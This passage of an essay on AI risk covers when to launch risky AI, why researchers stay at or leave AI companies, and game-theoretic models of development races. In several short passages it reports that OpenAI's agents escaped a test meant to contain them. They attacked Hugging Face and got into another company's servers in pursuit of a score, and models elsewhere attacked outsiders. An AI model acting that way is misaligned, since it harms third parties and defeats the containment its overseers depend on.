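Launching a risky AI may be better than never launching it but worse than launching it later. Jones mentions that it may be best to delay until people can make the AI safer, and Bostrom works out how long the delay should be. He assumes that people have a fixed chance m₀ of dying from other causes each year, which falls to m₁ after a successful launch, and that safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe at a steady rate r. Under these assumptions, people should launch when the remaining risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), because waiting any longer leads to more deaths than it prevents.

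Suppose the risk starts at 20% and halves every year, so its rate of decline, r, is 0.693. In Bostrom's model, the chance of dying from other causes is 1 in 40 a year and would fall to 1 in 1,400 after a successful launch. By his formula, the best choice is then to wait about two and a half years and launch at a risk of 3.4%. The 97% risk from his simplest model is therefore not a guide to how much risk people should accept when they can wait.

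Even this wait is probably too short. An annual death rate of 2.5% gives the right average life expectancy, but only about 0.8% of the world's population dies each year, or 170,000 people a day. With that rate, the same formula gives a wait of more than four years, until the risk is about 1%. Over those four years about 3% of people would die of other causes, and the rest would keep nearly all of the benefit.

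The case for waiting depends on whether the delay makes AI safer. If safety research makes hardly any progress, people die during the delay and the launch is hardly any safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives a similar rule for a laboratory that pauses partway through development. A month's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from later development by more than the risk that existing systems pose during that month. The rule assumes that the laboratory resumes at its old pace, but it may have more computing power by then and could go faster.

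Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the dangerous system itself, before anyone releases it widely. He therefore recommends moving quickly to that point and then pausing, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios, the pause lasts a few months or years. Dario Amodei similarly argues that a slowdown is worth more now than in 2023. The plan's weakness is that researchers must be able to study the system safely before anyone knows whether it is safe to release. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, when OpenAI thought it had them contained.

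Pauses can also go wrong. Bostrom warns that a ban could push the work towards less careful developers or into secret military programmes, and that a temporary halt could become permanent. He finds fewer of these dangers when the leading developer pauses by giving up part of its lead, because that pause ends automatically once a competitor catches up. But Amodei estimates that American frontier developers usually lead by a few months at most, which is too short for the two and a half years in Bostrom's formula, let alone four.

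## Why individuals take part

Bostrom's formula is about when humanity should launch a risky AI, while an individual engineer decides only whether to take a job at an AI company and, later, whether to keep it. Her choice needs special explanation only if she thinks the danger is large, because she then needs some reason why her own part in the work is acceptable.

### People who think the danger is small

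Yann LeCun left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist to start a company that builds AI on different principles. He argues that today's language models understand little about the physical world and plan badly, so enlarging them will not produce human-level intelligence. He also thinks people confuse intelligence with wanting power. In his view, humans try to dominate one another because they evolved as social animals, and engineers need not give machines that drive. He thinks engineers could build in objectives and limits, and make AI reliable as they did jet engines, through years of testing and redesign.

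TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State, quotes LeCun as saying that the biggest danger is "capture and centralized control" of AI, because AI will mediate everything people read and hear. If he is right, restricting AI to a few cautious companies would itself displace people by making them depend on those companies for what they know.

His point about power addresses the fear of a machine that wants to rule, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to beat a scoring system rather than gain power. The attack also weakens his point about language models, because the agents ran on them and still worked for days and got into another company's servers. He may be right that such models will never become superintelligent, but they can evidently do harm before they understand the world as people do.

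In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish what AI can do in a laboratory from how fast people adopt it. Factory owners who replaced their steam engines with electric motors gained little for decades, until they rebuilt their factories around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals, banks and governments to take as long to reorganise around AI, which would give people time to notice and correct problems.

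They also distinguish a system's ability from its power. A model with the skills to empty a bank account can do so only if it has access to one. They therefore want developers and users to rely on strict permissions, monitoring and automatic cut-offs, which work even if the model is badly aligned.

The events of 2026 partly support this view. Better containment would have protected Hugging Face, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. But the agents obtained access that nobody had given them, so ability and power are less separate than they suggest. Slow adoption by hospitals also does not slow an AI company, which can use a new model for its own research as soon as training ends, though Anthropic has a voluntary waiting period of 14 days.

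### What researchers say in surveys

AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading conferences and journals in 2023. About a tenth replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the group removed people it had invited by mistake.

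For the main question, respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (English wording from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18%. AI Impacts combined the 1,489 answers to three versions of the question and found that 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

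The question covers both destroying and displacing humanity, so the answers do not show how likely the researchers think extinction is, though they are often read that way. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, told TVW that the median researcher sees roughly a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all". A respondent who thought machines would permanently take over every important decision but leave everyone alive could have given the same answer.

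Researchers also disagree widely about the risk of AI doom. The commentator Richard Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of them put it at 1% or lower, and a quarter at 25% or higher. Small changes in a question's wording can also change the answers. The researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead about automating every occupation, they gave an even chance by 2098.

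Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised how the 2023 survey framed the extinction question. Another worry is that people who fear AI are more likely to reply. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace answers that the invitation did not mention risk and that about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. The median was also 5% among people who said they had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. This is good evidence that activists did not produce the result, but it also means that many answers came from people who had barely considered the question. AI Impacts itself calls the answers rough estimates.

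Asking a different group can change the result far more. At a public event on the subject at Harvard, the audience's median estimate beforehand was about 50%, mostly because worried people go to such events. In another survey that Portfolio cites, 4,000 or more AI researchers could name any concern, and only 3% named existential risk as their main one. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of risk. For 18 of those risks, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 above 10%, but a loss of $100 billion was enough to count as one.

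In the AI Impacts survey, 34% of respondents wanted AI to develop faster over the next five years, 34% wanted it slower and 29% preferred the current speed. Two years later, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half wanted to slow or stop frontier development. Opinion may have shifted after the incidents of that summer, but we can't tell by how much because the two surveys used different questions.

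In the 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 68% of researchers thought that good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, so most of them did not expect their work to lead to disaster. Almost half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

### When one mistake is enough

When developers disagree about the danger, the most optimistic one can decide for everybody. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. It arises when any one of several actors can do something that affects them all, and each acts on its own judgement. Even if they all mean well and most correctly decide against acting, one is likely to go ahead.

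Suppose ten developers are considering a project that is unsafe. Each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe and proceeding, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one proceeds is about 65%. With 20 developers it rises to about 88%, although each is as careful as before.

Real developers read the same papers and hire each other's staff, so they often make the same mistakes. If each had a 10% chance of error and all relied on one faulty safety test, they would all be right or all be wrong, and the chance that at least one proceeds would stay at 10% however many developers there were. If half of each developer's 10% chance of error came from a shared test and the rest from its own mistakes, the chance that at least one proceeds would be about 45% with ten developers and 68% with 20.

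Shared errors make the curse milder, but they also make agreement weaker evidence of safety. If the developers' mistakes were independent, all ten would wrongly approve a project only once in ten billion cases, so unanimous approval would be excellent evidence that it was safe. With the partly shared test, all ten would be wrong in about one case in twenty.

Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that an actor in this position should give weight to what the others think, for example by proceeding only if most of them would. If errors are independent, the chance that at least six of the ten wrongly approve a project is about one in 7,000. Requiring everyone's approval would block too many safe projects. If each developer has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking a safe project dangerous, someone will veto it 65% of the time.

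In 1939, Leo Szilard asked other physicists to keep their uranium research secret. Most were willing, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published its measurement of the neutrons that fission releases. Within days, German scientists had alerted their government to the possibility of a bomb. Although he had no wish to help Germany, Joliot-Curie valued open science and doubted that secrecy would last.

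### The normal excuse

In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, left Google to speak freely about the technology's dangers. He told The New York Times that part of him now regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't.

According to the replaceability argument, refusing to do harmful work achieves little if someone else will do it instead. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a difficult case in 1973. George, a chemist with a family to support, cannot find work. A friend offers to get him a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons, although George opposes such weapons. If he refuses, the job will go to a man who will pursue the research with more enthusiasm. If only the consequences count, George should accept. Williams thought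 this reasoning left out something important, because George would have to treat his deepest convictions as one more preference to weigh.

The argument that someone else would do the work anyway fails if the replacement is less skilled or starts later. A company that loses one of many similar programmers may find an equally good one within weeks. But few people know how to run the largest training runs, and a replacement who needs six months to learn will do less in that time, so leaving slows the work a little.

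A small delay can matter if the danger is as great as the person believes. In the earlier example, a 20% risk of extinction halved every year as safety research advanced. At that rate, delaying superintelligence by one hour would save about 130,000 lives on average, while about 7,000 people would die of other causes in the meantime. The 20% is invented, and most resignations would delay the field by much less than an hour, if at all. The number of lives saved also depends on safety research continuing at full speed. But anyone who accepts figures like these can't dismiss her own effect just because it is small.

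A replacement may also differ from the person who leaves in caution, not only in skill. If she was unusually cautious, her replacement will probably be less so, and her departure could make the work more dangerous. If she was unusually talented but no more cautious than average, her departure would slow the work without making it more reckless. The same argument can therefore favour staying for one employee and leaving for another.

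The replaceability argument also leaves out what people can do together. In 1975 the philosopher Jonathan Glover imagined a hundred bandits who each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. Out of guilt, they switch to each taking one bean from every bowl. No bandit now makes a noticeable difference to any villager, but the villagers go just as hungry. Likewise, each engineer at a company might be replaceable, though the whole group is not. In July 2026 hundreds of AI employees signed an open letter calling for a slowdown, according to NDTV's *“AI Could Kill All Humans”, Then Why Race To Build It*.

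### Doing safety work from inside

The best reason to stay at a company whose work one fears is to make that work safer. NDTV compares this to space travel, which people can study from the ground but test only by going up. A researcher who wants to know whether a frontier model deceives its testers needs access to that model. An outsider may get access late or with restrictions, but an employee can examine the model during training and argue for changes before release.

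Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, published interviews in 2026 with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. One of them is Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of models at Google DeepMind. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, he puts the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, which he considers absurdly high. He said he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risk.

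Jeffrey Ladish, who left Anthropic and went on to run Palisade, concluded the opposite, that AI needs real government oversight. The interviews show how some worried people reason, but not how common their views are. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and members of safety teams are over-represented. Palisade had also published only 12 of the 22 interviews it recorded.

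Critics of working from inside reply that the presence of safety researchers reassures a company's customers, regulators and new recruits, and that their discoveries can make its products more attractive. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for giving AI goals that are hard to write down, by training it on people's judgements of which of two behaviours was better. OpenAI later used the method to turn a program that continued text into one that followed instructions, which helped make ChatGPT a commercial success. Christiano has defended the work, partly with the replaceability argument, since he thinks companies would soon have found something similar.

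An employee can check whether her influence is real by asking what the company has given up because of its safety staff. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024 after deciding that OpenAI had given up too little. The company had promised his team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by 2023, but he said the team had struggled to get enough and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". He then joined Anthropic to continue the same research, having lost confidence in OpenAI's management but not in working on safety from inside an AI company.

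Umoh describes the choice using the economist Albert Hirschman's terms "exit" and "voice". Employees have access and influence if they stay but can speak freely if they leave. Hirschman also saw that managers take a complaint more seriously when they believe the employee might leave, but that if the people who care most leave early, those who remain complain less effectively.

### A resignation and the reaction inside

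Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, aged 27, after three years of pretraining research at OpenAI and then Anthropic. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". In his account, researchers see the danger and continue because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He thought that private companies should not make such a decision alone. He also described the companies' safety work as inadequate to the pressure on it rather than fake, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out.

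An Anthropic employee quit and left the AI industry, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that he asked other employees to rethink their work. His online post had more than 150 million views within two days. Joseph Rotblat, by contrast, had to hide his reason for leaving the Manhattan Project, and none of his colleagues followed him.

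Many of Coxon's colleagues agreed with him. *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday*, a New York Times report in The Straits Times based on interviews with a dozen employees of several companies, quotes messages from Anthropic's internal chat. "It's what we've all been saying," one employee wrote. Another wrote that Coxon had taken "the group chat public". Six of those interviewed said that AI workers were urging top executives to pause development until proper safeguards existed. Some workers had formed groups, including a Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. Coxon's exit seems to have made these employees bolder in using voice.

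The estimates that such people give are hard to compare. Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10% covers the next decade, and Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that he considers the risk from today's models low. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts extinction at about 50%, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Irving gave no period in that statement, and Williams was assuming there would be no regulation or coordinated slowdown. An employee who gives a figure like 70% on that assumption may be working toward regulation that would lower the risk.

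According to SMARTmania, Irving told Reuters that the companies exaggerate how much of the race is a coordination problem, and that they could stop on their own.

People also resign for other reasons. Alex Turner left Google DeepMind after it signed a deal with the Pentagon. When Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned earlier in 2026, he wrote that the world was in peril from a series of connected crises, "not just from AI, or bioweapons" (quoted in PC Gamer). A count of departures would group all of these people together even though they objected to different things.

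### Technically sweet

Some people continue because the problem fascinates them. The best-known example is Robert Oppenheimer's change of mind about the hydrogen bomb. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, American officials considered a crash programme to build a weapon that would fuse hydrogen and could be a thousand times more powerful. Oppenheimer chaired the committee of scientists that advised the Atomic Energy Commission, which recommended against the programme that October. He and five other members wrote that such a bomb might become a weapon of genocide. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi went further, calling it "an evil thing considered in any light".

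President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue in January 1950, but nobody had a design that worked. Calculations that year indicated that the leading design, which used an atomic bomb to ignite one end of a mass of hydrogen fuel, would fizzle out. Early in 1951 Stanislaw Ulam and Edward Teller got round the problem by proposing to use the energy of an atomic bomb to compress a separate container of fuel before it ignited. Oppenheimer heard the details at a meeting in Princeton that June and supported going ahead. The first full test, in November 1952, released about 700 times as much energy as the Hiroshima bomb.

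At his 1954 security clearance hearing, Oppenheimer compared the hydrogen bomb programmes of 1949 and 1951. He called the first a tortured thing that might not have made technical sense, and the second "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that". When people see something technically sweet, he said, they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after they have succeeded. He could not imagine that his committee's 1949 report, which opposed developing the bomb, would have had the same tone if the committee had known what it learned by 1951.

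This is a disturbing comment on a report that mentioned genocide, because a better design does not make a bomb any less murderous. But more than curiosity had changed. The president had already decided the matter, the United States was fighting in Korea, and a design that worked for the Americans would probably work for the Soviet Union too. Oppenheimer was also defending himself against the charge that he had obstructed the bomb out of disloyalty, so he had reason to make his earlier opposition sound technical.

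Hans Bethe at first refused to work on the hydrogen bomb, then joined after the Korean War began. He later said that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't, and that he thought he might be a force for disarmament at Los Alamos. This reasoning had seemed quite logical to him, but he sometimes wished he were a more consistent idealist.

Hinton used to paraphrase Oppenheimer's remark when people asked how he could work on something dangerous, but he had stopped by 2023. The New Yorker reported that when Bostrom asked him in 2015 why he continued, Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". His unusually candid answer suggests that a person can have a respectable argument for continuing and also know that it is not his real motive.

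### Pay, status and the hope of cures

AI companies pay very well. In a sponsored message in Hanania's newsletter, the start-up Mechanize offered software engineers a base salary of $300,000 to $400,000 plus bonuses, and presented the job as a chance to help with AI alignment. Larger companies also give staff shares that vest only if they stay long enough. Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his would have vested, and told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation.

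When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he believed this would cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the condition after it became public, and he kept the shares. Such an arrangement gives current employees a reason to be optimistic about the company and discourages former employees from criticising it, so outsiders hear less criticism than there is.

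None of this proves that those who stay are dishonest, because money can influence people who are trying to be fair. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues showed this in an experiment published in 1995. They gave students the evidence from a lawsuit over a road accident and assigned them to argue for one side. Before negotiating, each student privately guessed how much a judge would award, with a bonus for accuracy. Among students who knew their role while reading the evidence, those on the injured man's side guessed about $18,600 more than their opponents. The gap was about $6,900 among students who learned their role only after reading.

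The students' interests seem to have affected mainly how they read the evidence, since those who already knew their side had a reason to find some facts more convincing than others. By analogy, a researcher's view of AI risk deserves more trust if she formed it before she joined an AI company. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told her interviewers to be suspicious of her because DeepMind pays her.

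People also want status, and may want it more once they have money. The team that first builds a superintelligence, or first makes one safe, could expect a place in history. Scientists have always competed for credit, and their competition usually benefits everyone else. But a researcher who wants to be first has just as much reason to hurry when hurrying is dangerous.

Hope for cures is often sincere and personal. Dario Amodei told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in 2025 that his father had died of a rare illness in 2006, and that within a few years a discovery had made it curable in most cases. A person with that experience knows that people can die when medical research is delayed. He also has a reason to think more about the patients a pause would fail to save than about the people a launch might kill, because the patients are already ill and the other deaths are only possible.

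### Moral disengagement

The psychologist Albert Bandura studied how people with ordinary moral standards come to do things that those standards condemn. He thought that they usually keep the standards but stop applying them to what they are doing, which he called moral disengagement. They may justify a harmful act by a worthy purpose, describe it in mild language or compare it with something worse. They may hold their superiors responsible or spread responsibility across a group. They may also play down the consequences, dehumanise the victims or blame them for what happened.

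In a 1975 experiment, Bandura and two colleagues told male students to punish other people's bad decisions with electric shocks, which were not real. The students gave stronger shocks if they had overheard someone describe those people as animals. They also gave stronger shocks if they thought the shock level would be the average of several supervisors' choices rather than their own choice alone. The researchers varied these conditions themselves, so the experiment is good evidence that dehumanising people and sharing responsibility can cause harsher behaviour, at least during a short laboratory session.

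Evidence from outside the laboratory is broader but weaker. In 2014, Gianluca Gini and colleagues combined studies of nearly 18,000 children and teenagers and found a modest correlation (0.28) between moral disengagement and aggression. In 2005, Michael Osofsky, Bandura and Philip Zimbardo found that members of execution teams in American prisons justified their work and denied responsibility more than guards who took no part. But the executioners may have adopted these attitudes afterwards to live with what they had done, or volunteered because they already held them.

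In 2009, Jenny White, Bandura and Lisa Bero looked for the same mechanisms in documents from the tobacco, lead, vinyl chloride and silica industries. They found all but one in each industry. Thomas Midgley's claim that the men who died making leaded petrol had been careless fits the theory well, since it blames the victims. But finding an excuse in a document doesn't show that the writer would have acted differently without it.

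Applying Bandura's theory to AI raises a further problem, because an excuse can also be true. Someone who says "Our competitors would be less careful" is comparing their own conduct with something worse, as Bandura described, but the competitors may in fact be less careful. The theory offers no way to tell whether they are. It is more useful to ask what the speaker would do if the claim turned out to be false, for instance if every competitor agreed to stop and outsiders could check that they had.

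The most worried employees also fit only part of the pattern. People who play down consequences do not usually announce that their work may kill everyone, as Hubinger did under his own name. Shared responsibility fits these employees better, because hundreds of people at a frontier developer each contribute a small part of a model, and each can reasonably say that somebody else decided to train it. In Bandura's experiment, the students who knew that they alone would set the shock level chose weaker shocks. A company could apply this finding by requiring a few named people to approve each large training run and to record beforehand how likely they think it is to end in disaster.

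## Why competitors go faster than they think safe

Even if a company named the people responsible for every training run, those people might approve a speed they considered dangerous because they expected a competitor to overtake them otherwise. In this kind of race, each developer gains by being first and gives up some safety to go faster, though all of them may wish the race were slower. Whether anyone slows down depends on how bad a disaster would be compared with losing, and on what each developer believes the others will do.

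### A game for two developers

Suppose two developers compete for a prize of 100, and each must choose to go fast or slow. If they choose the same speed, they split the prize equally. If one is faster, it gets 90 and the other gets 10. The chance of disaster is 2% if both go slow, 10% if one goes fast and 20% if both do. A disaster destroys the prize and costs each developer a further amount, D. (All these numbers are invented.)

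If both go slow, each has a 98% chance of receiving 50, which is worth 49 on average, and a 2% chance of losing D. The table shows the results for developer A, all calculated this way, and B is in the same position.

| | B goes slow | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| A goes slow | 49 − 0.02D | 9 − 0.1D |
| A goes fast | 81 − 0.1D | 40 − 0.2D |

If B goes slow, going fast raises A's expected prize money by 32 and its expected loss from disaster by 0.08D, so A does better going fast if D is below 400. If B goes fast, going fast raises A's expected prize money by 31 and its expected loss by 0.1D, so A does better going fast if D is below 310.

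So when D is below 310, going fast is the better choice whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so both go fast. With D at 100, each gets 20 on average, but would get 47 if both went slow. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither developer has misjudged the danger, but slowing down alone would reduce a developer's average from 20 to −1.

When D is above 400, going slow is better for each developer whatever its rival does, and fear of disaster is enough to end the race. Between 310 and 400, each does best by doing the opposite of the other. At 350, for example, going fast gains A 4 if B is slow but loses it 4 if B is fast. This is like the game of chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A developer that convinces its rival it will never slow down gets the larger share, so both have a reason to sound committed to going fast. If neither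 slows down, they run the full 20% risk.

At these middling values of D, the outcome depends on whether the first or the second developer to go fast adds more risk. In the figures above, the first raises the risk by 8 percentage points and the second by another 10. If a single fast developer brought the risk to 15%, the second would add only 5. Then, for any D between about 212 and 630, each developer would do best by copying the other. They would both go slow if they trusted each other and both go fast if they didn't. Rivals who use the same methods may well be in this position, because they would make many of the same mistakes, so the second would add little new danger.

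### When losing is as bad as disaster

In the game so far, the slower developer gets a smaller share of the prize. Governments fear a much worse outcome, in which the loser is at the winner's mercy. To represent that fear, we can treat the shares as chances of winning the whole prize, so that each developer has a 50% chance if their speeds are equal, and the faster one has a 90% chance if they differ. We also suppose that the loser suffers the same loss, D, as in a disaster.

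Every result except a safe victory now means a loss of D, so each developer should maximise its chance of a safe victory. If B goes slow, A's chance is 49% if it also goes slow (half of 98%) and 81% if it goes fast (90% of 90%). If B goes fast, A's chance is 9% if it goes slow and 40% if it goes fast. Going fast is better in both cases, however large D is. A larger D strengthens the case for speed, because it makes coming second worse.

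With these numbers, going fast is still the better choice at any D as long as losing is at least a quarter as bad as disaster. If losing is only a hundredth as bad, the results are close to those of the first version, and the prospect of a bad enough disaster stops the race. Two people who agree about the chance of extinction can therefore disagree about racing because one fears the rival more.

### What a lead can buy

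Formal models of the AI race go back to *Racing to the Precipice*, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. In their model, each team has some level of ability and chooses a safety level. The team with the highest ability minus safety level builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI causes no disaster. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at something in between, depending on how hostile the teams are.

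Suppose A is ahead of B by 0.2, both know this, and each values the other's safe victory at half its own. If A chose perfect safety, B could win with a safety level just under 0.8. B would prefer that to a victory for A, which is worth only 0.5 to it. A must therefore cut its own safety to 0.4, where B no longer gains by undercutting it. B could then win at a safety level of 0.2, or let A win and get half of 0.4, which is the same. A wins, with a 60% chance of disaster. If each valued the other's victory at nothing, A would have to cut its safety to 0.2. If each valued the other's victory at half its own but A's lead were 0.5, A could choose perfect safety.

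The race is most dangerous when the rivals are nearly level. Extra teams can add to the danger, and so can knowledge of a rival's progress, which *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes as an information hazard. A team that knows it is just behind can take the lead by giving up a little safety, while the same cut only slightly improves the chances of a team that has no idea who is ahead.

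### When the danger cancels out

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the size of a shared disaster does not deter anyone. In the paper, two countries compete to deploy AGI. The first to deploy it takes nearly the whole prize if the AI is safe, but both suffer the same ruin if it isn't.

Suppose deployment costs 10 and has an 80% chance of being safe, and each country loses 1,000 if it isn't. The leader expects to receive 80% of the prize, minus 10 for deployment and 200 for the danger. The follower receives none of the prize but also expects to lose 200, because the leader's mistake ruins both countries. The 200 therefore cancels out when a country compares leading with following, so it will deploy if 80% of the prize is worth more than 10, which is true of any prize above 12.5.

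But the leader can expect to gain only if the prize is above 262.5. The two countries together can expect to gain only if it is above 512.5, because the follower's expected loss counts too. When the prize is between 12.5 and 262.5, a country rushes to deploy an AI that it expects to leave it worse off. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". A worse disaster widens the range, because the upper limit rises and the lower limit stays the same.

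Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A government that doesn't strike first avoids a war as long as the other side also holds back, so the more destructive the war would be, the more reason it has to wait. In Tan's race, waiting doesn't protect a country, because its rival deploys instead.

The result depends on what each country thinks will happen if it waits. Tan compares deploying now with letting the rival deploy now, at the same level of danger. In the worked game, D did not cancel out, because a developer that went slow made disaster less likely for both. A real country's restraint could also reduce the danger if it led the rival to slow down or gave researchers time to improve safety. In a 2025 model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon of RAND, an American research institute, cooperation can be stable when the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being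 first, as Tan acknowledges. Their players choose before the race begins. Tan's are already racing and treat the rival's speed as fixed, so Tan's model is a better guide to the last weeks of a race than to the years before them.

Companies that consider themselves safer than their rivals also have a reason to race. If a developer believes that its own AI would be safe 90% of the time and its rival's only 80%, then getting there first lowers the chance of ruin, by its own estimate, from 20% to 10%. The worse it thinks ruin would be, the more reason it has to hurry. Both rivals can believe they are the safer one, though at most one of them can be right.

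Tan predicts that even a limited disaster would not slow the race, because the winner would still take the prize. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training after their models attacked outsiders, which is some evidence against this, although the pauses were short and neither company left the race. Tan proposes sharing the prize. In the example above, the leader would wait until deployment was worthwhile for both only if the loser were guaranteed about 49% of the prize.

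### Racing or pacing

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a more hopeful conclusion by modeling two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any moment. In their model, AI carries no risk below a safety threshold, which rises steadily as alignment research advances. Once the leading firm's AI exceeds the threshold, disaster can strike at any time, and going further above it never lowers the risk. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

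The firms race if the risk is low and settle into what Fudenberg and Koh call pacing if it is high. In pacing, the leader stops some distance above the threshold and waits for the other firm to catch up, and then they advance together no faster than safety does. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can last, because neither firm gains by being the only one to change, so two equally dangerous industries could behave quite differently. Faster progress on safety and more patient firms both favour pacing, though even very fast progress on safety does not rule out a race.

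Profit-seeking firms can accept a very high risk of disaster. If, to take invented figures, profits grow by 40% a year when both firms race and by 20% when they keep pace with safety, two firms that start level at the threshold would both prefer to race unless racing brought disaster at a rate of more than 20% a year. They accept this much risk because, in the model, they lose only their own future profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms that also cared about the harm to society would keep pace with safety more readily.

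Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. A firm that can develop AI privately for some time before deploying it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, so it has more to gain by sprinting. In the 2016 model, however, knowing about a rival is dangerous, because teams choose only once and can use what they learn only to judge how much safety they must give up. Firms that choose repeatedly can answer a rival's sprint with one of their own, which gives the rival a reason not to start. Tan expects inspections to calm the race while everyone is far from the finish, then set off a sprint when one side sees that the other is about to win.

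Roussel and colleagues ask when two states would stop developing superintelligence out of self-interest. Their model assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and that pausing is completely safe. In the model, both states pause if catastrophe would be bad enough. If they fear it less, both race, particularly when they are nearly level. Between these outcomes, there are cases where each state will pause if it trusts the other to do so. There are also cases where the leader pauses but the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. States find it easier to pause if the winner would gain less over the loser, or if nobody is sure that superintelligence can be built.

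These results depend on the premise that catastrophe can be far worse than losing to the rival, which the second version of the worked game leaves out. The 15% is a judgement based on surveys of researchers. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence. Even so, Roussel and colleagues concede that there is little room for a moratorium now, and expect more room as fear of losing control spreads.

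### How much of the hurry comes from the prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how competition affects the speed and risk of AI development. In its scenario, three laboratories start with an AI that can automate the engineering of new models, and continue until an AI surpasses human scientists in every field. If the laboratories race, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. If they follow a common rule designed to serve all three, it takes 69 months and the risk falls to about 4%.

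Competition makes the laboratories hurry for two reasons. A laboratory that speeds up is more likely to win the commercial prize at the others' expense, and it considers only its own share of the danger it creates for all three. Gan finds that the prize matters more. Removing the contest for the prize, while each laboratory still ignores the danger to the others, closes more than 90% of the gap between the two levels of risk. The prize accounts for less of the gap if one removes the two forces in the opposite order, and its average share across both orders is 65%. That average falls to 44% if racing carries a 25% risk instead of 75%.

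These percentages describe a scenario and are not Gan's estimates for real companies. The 18 months and the 75% come from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan sets the strength of competition at whatever level makes the laboratories choose that speed. The model therefore cannot prove that competition drives real laboratories. It shows how strong competition would have to be for them to behave this way, and for takeoffs shorter than about 13 months, no strength of competition fits.

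The model is more useful for comparing changes to the race. When one laboratory slows to the common pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, so much of the danger remains. Each laboratory races harder when it has more rivals. The White House accord of September 2026 does not slow the laboratories, because it sets no limit on speed. If they all published every discovery immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the common pace. In practice, companies publish late and keep some research private, and what they publish also reaches foreign rivals.

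### Racing in the laboratory

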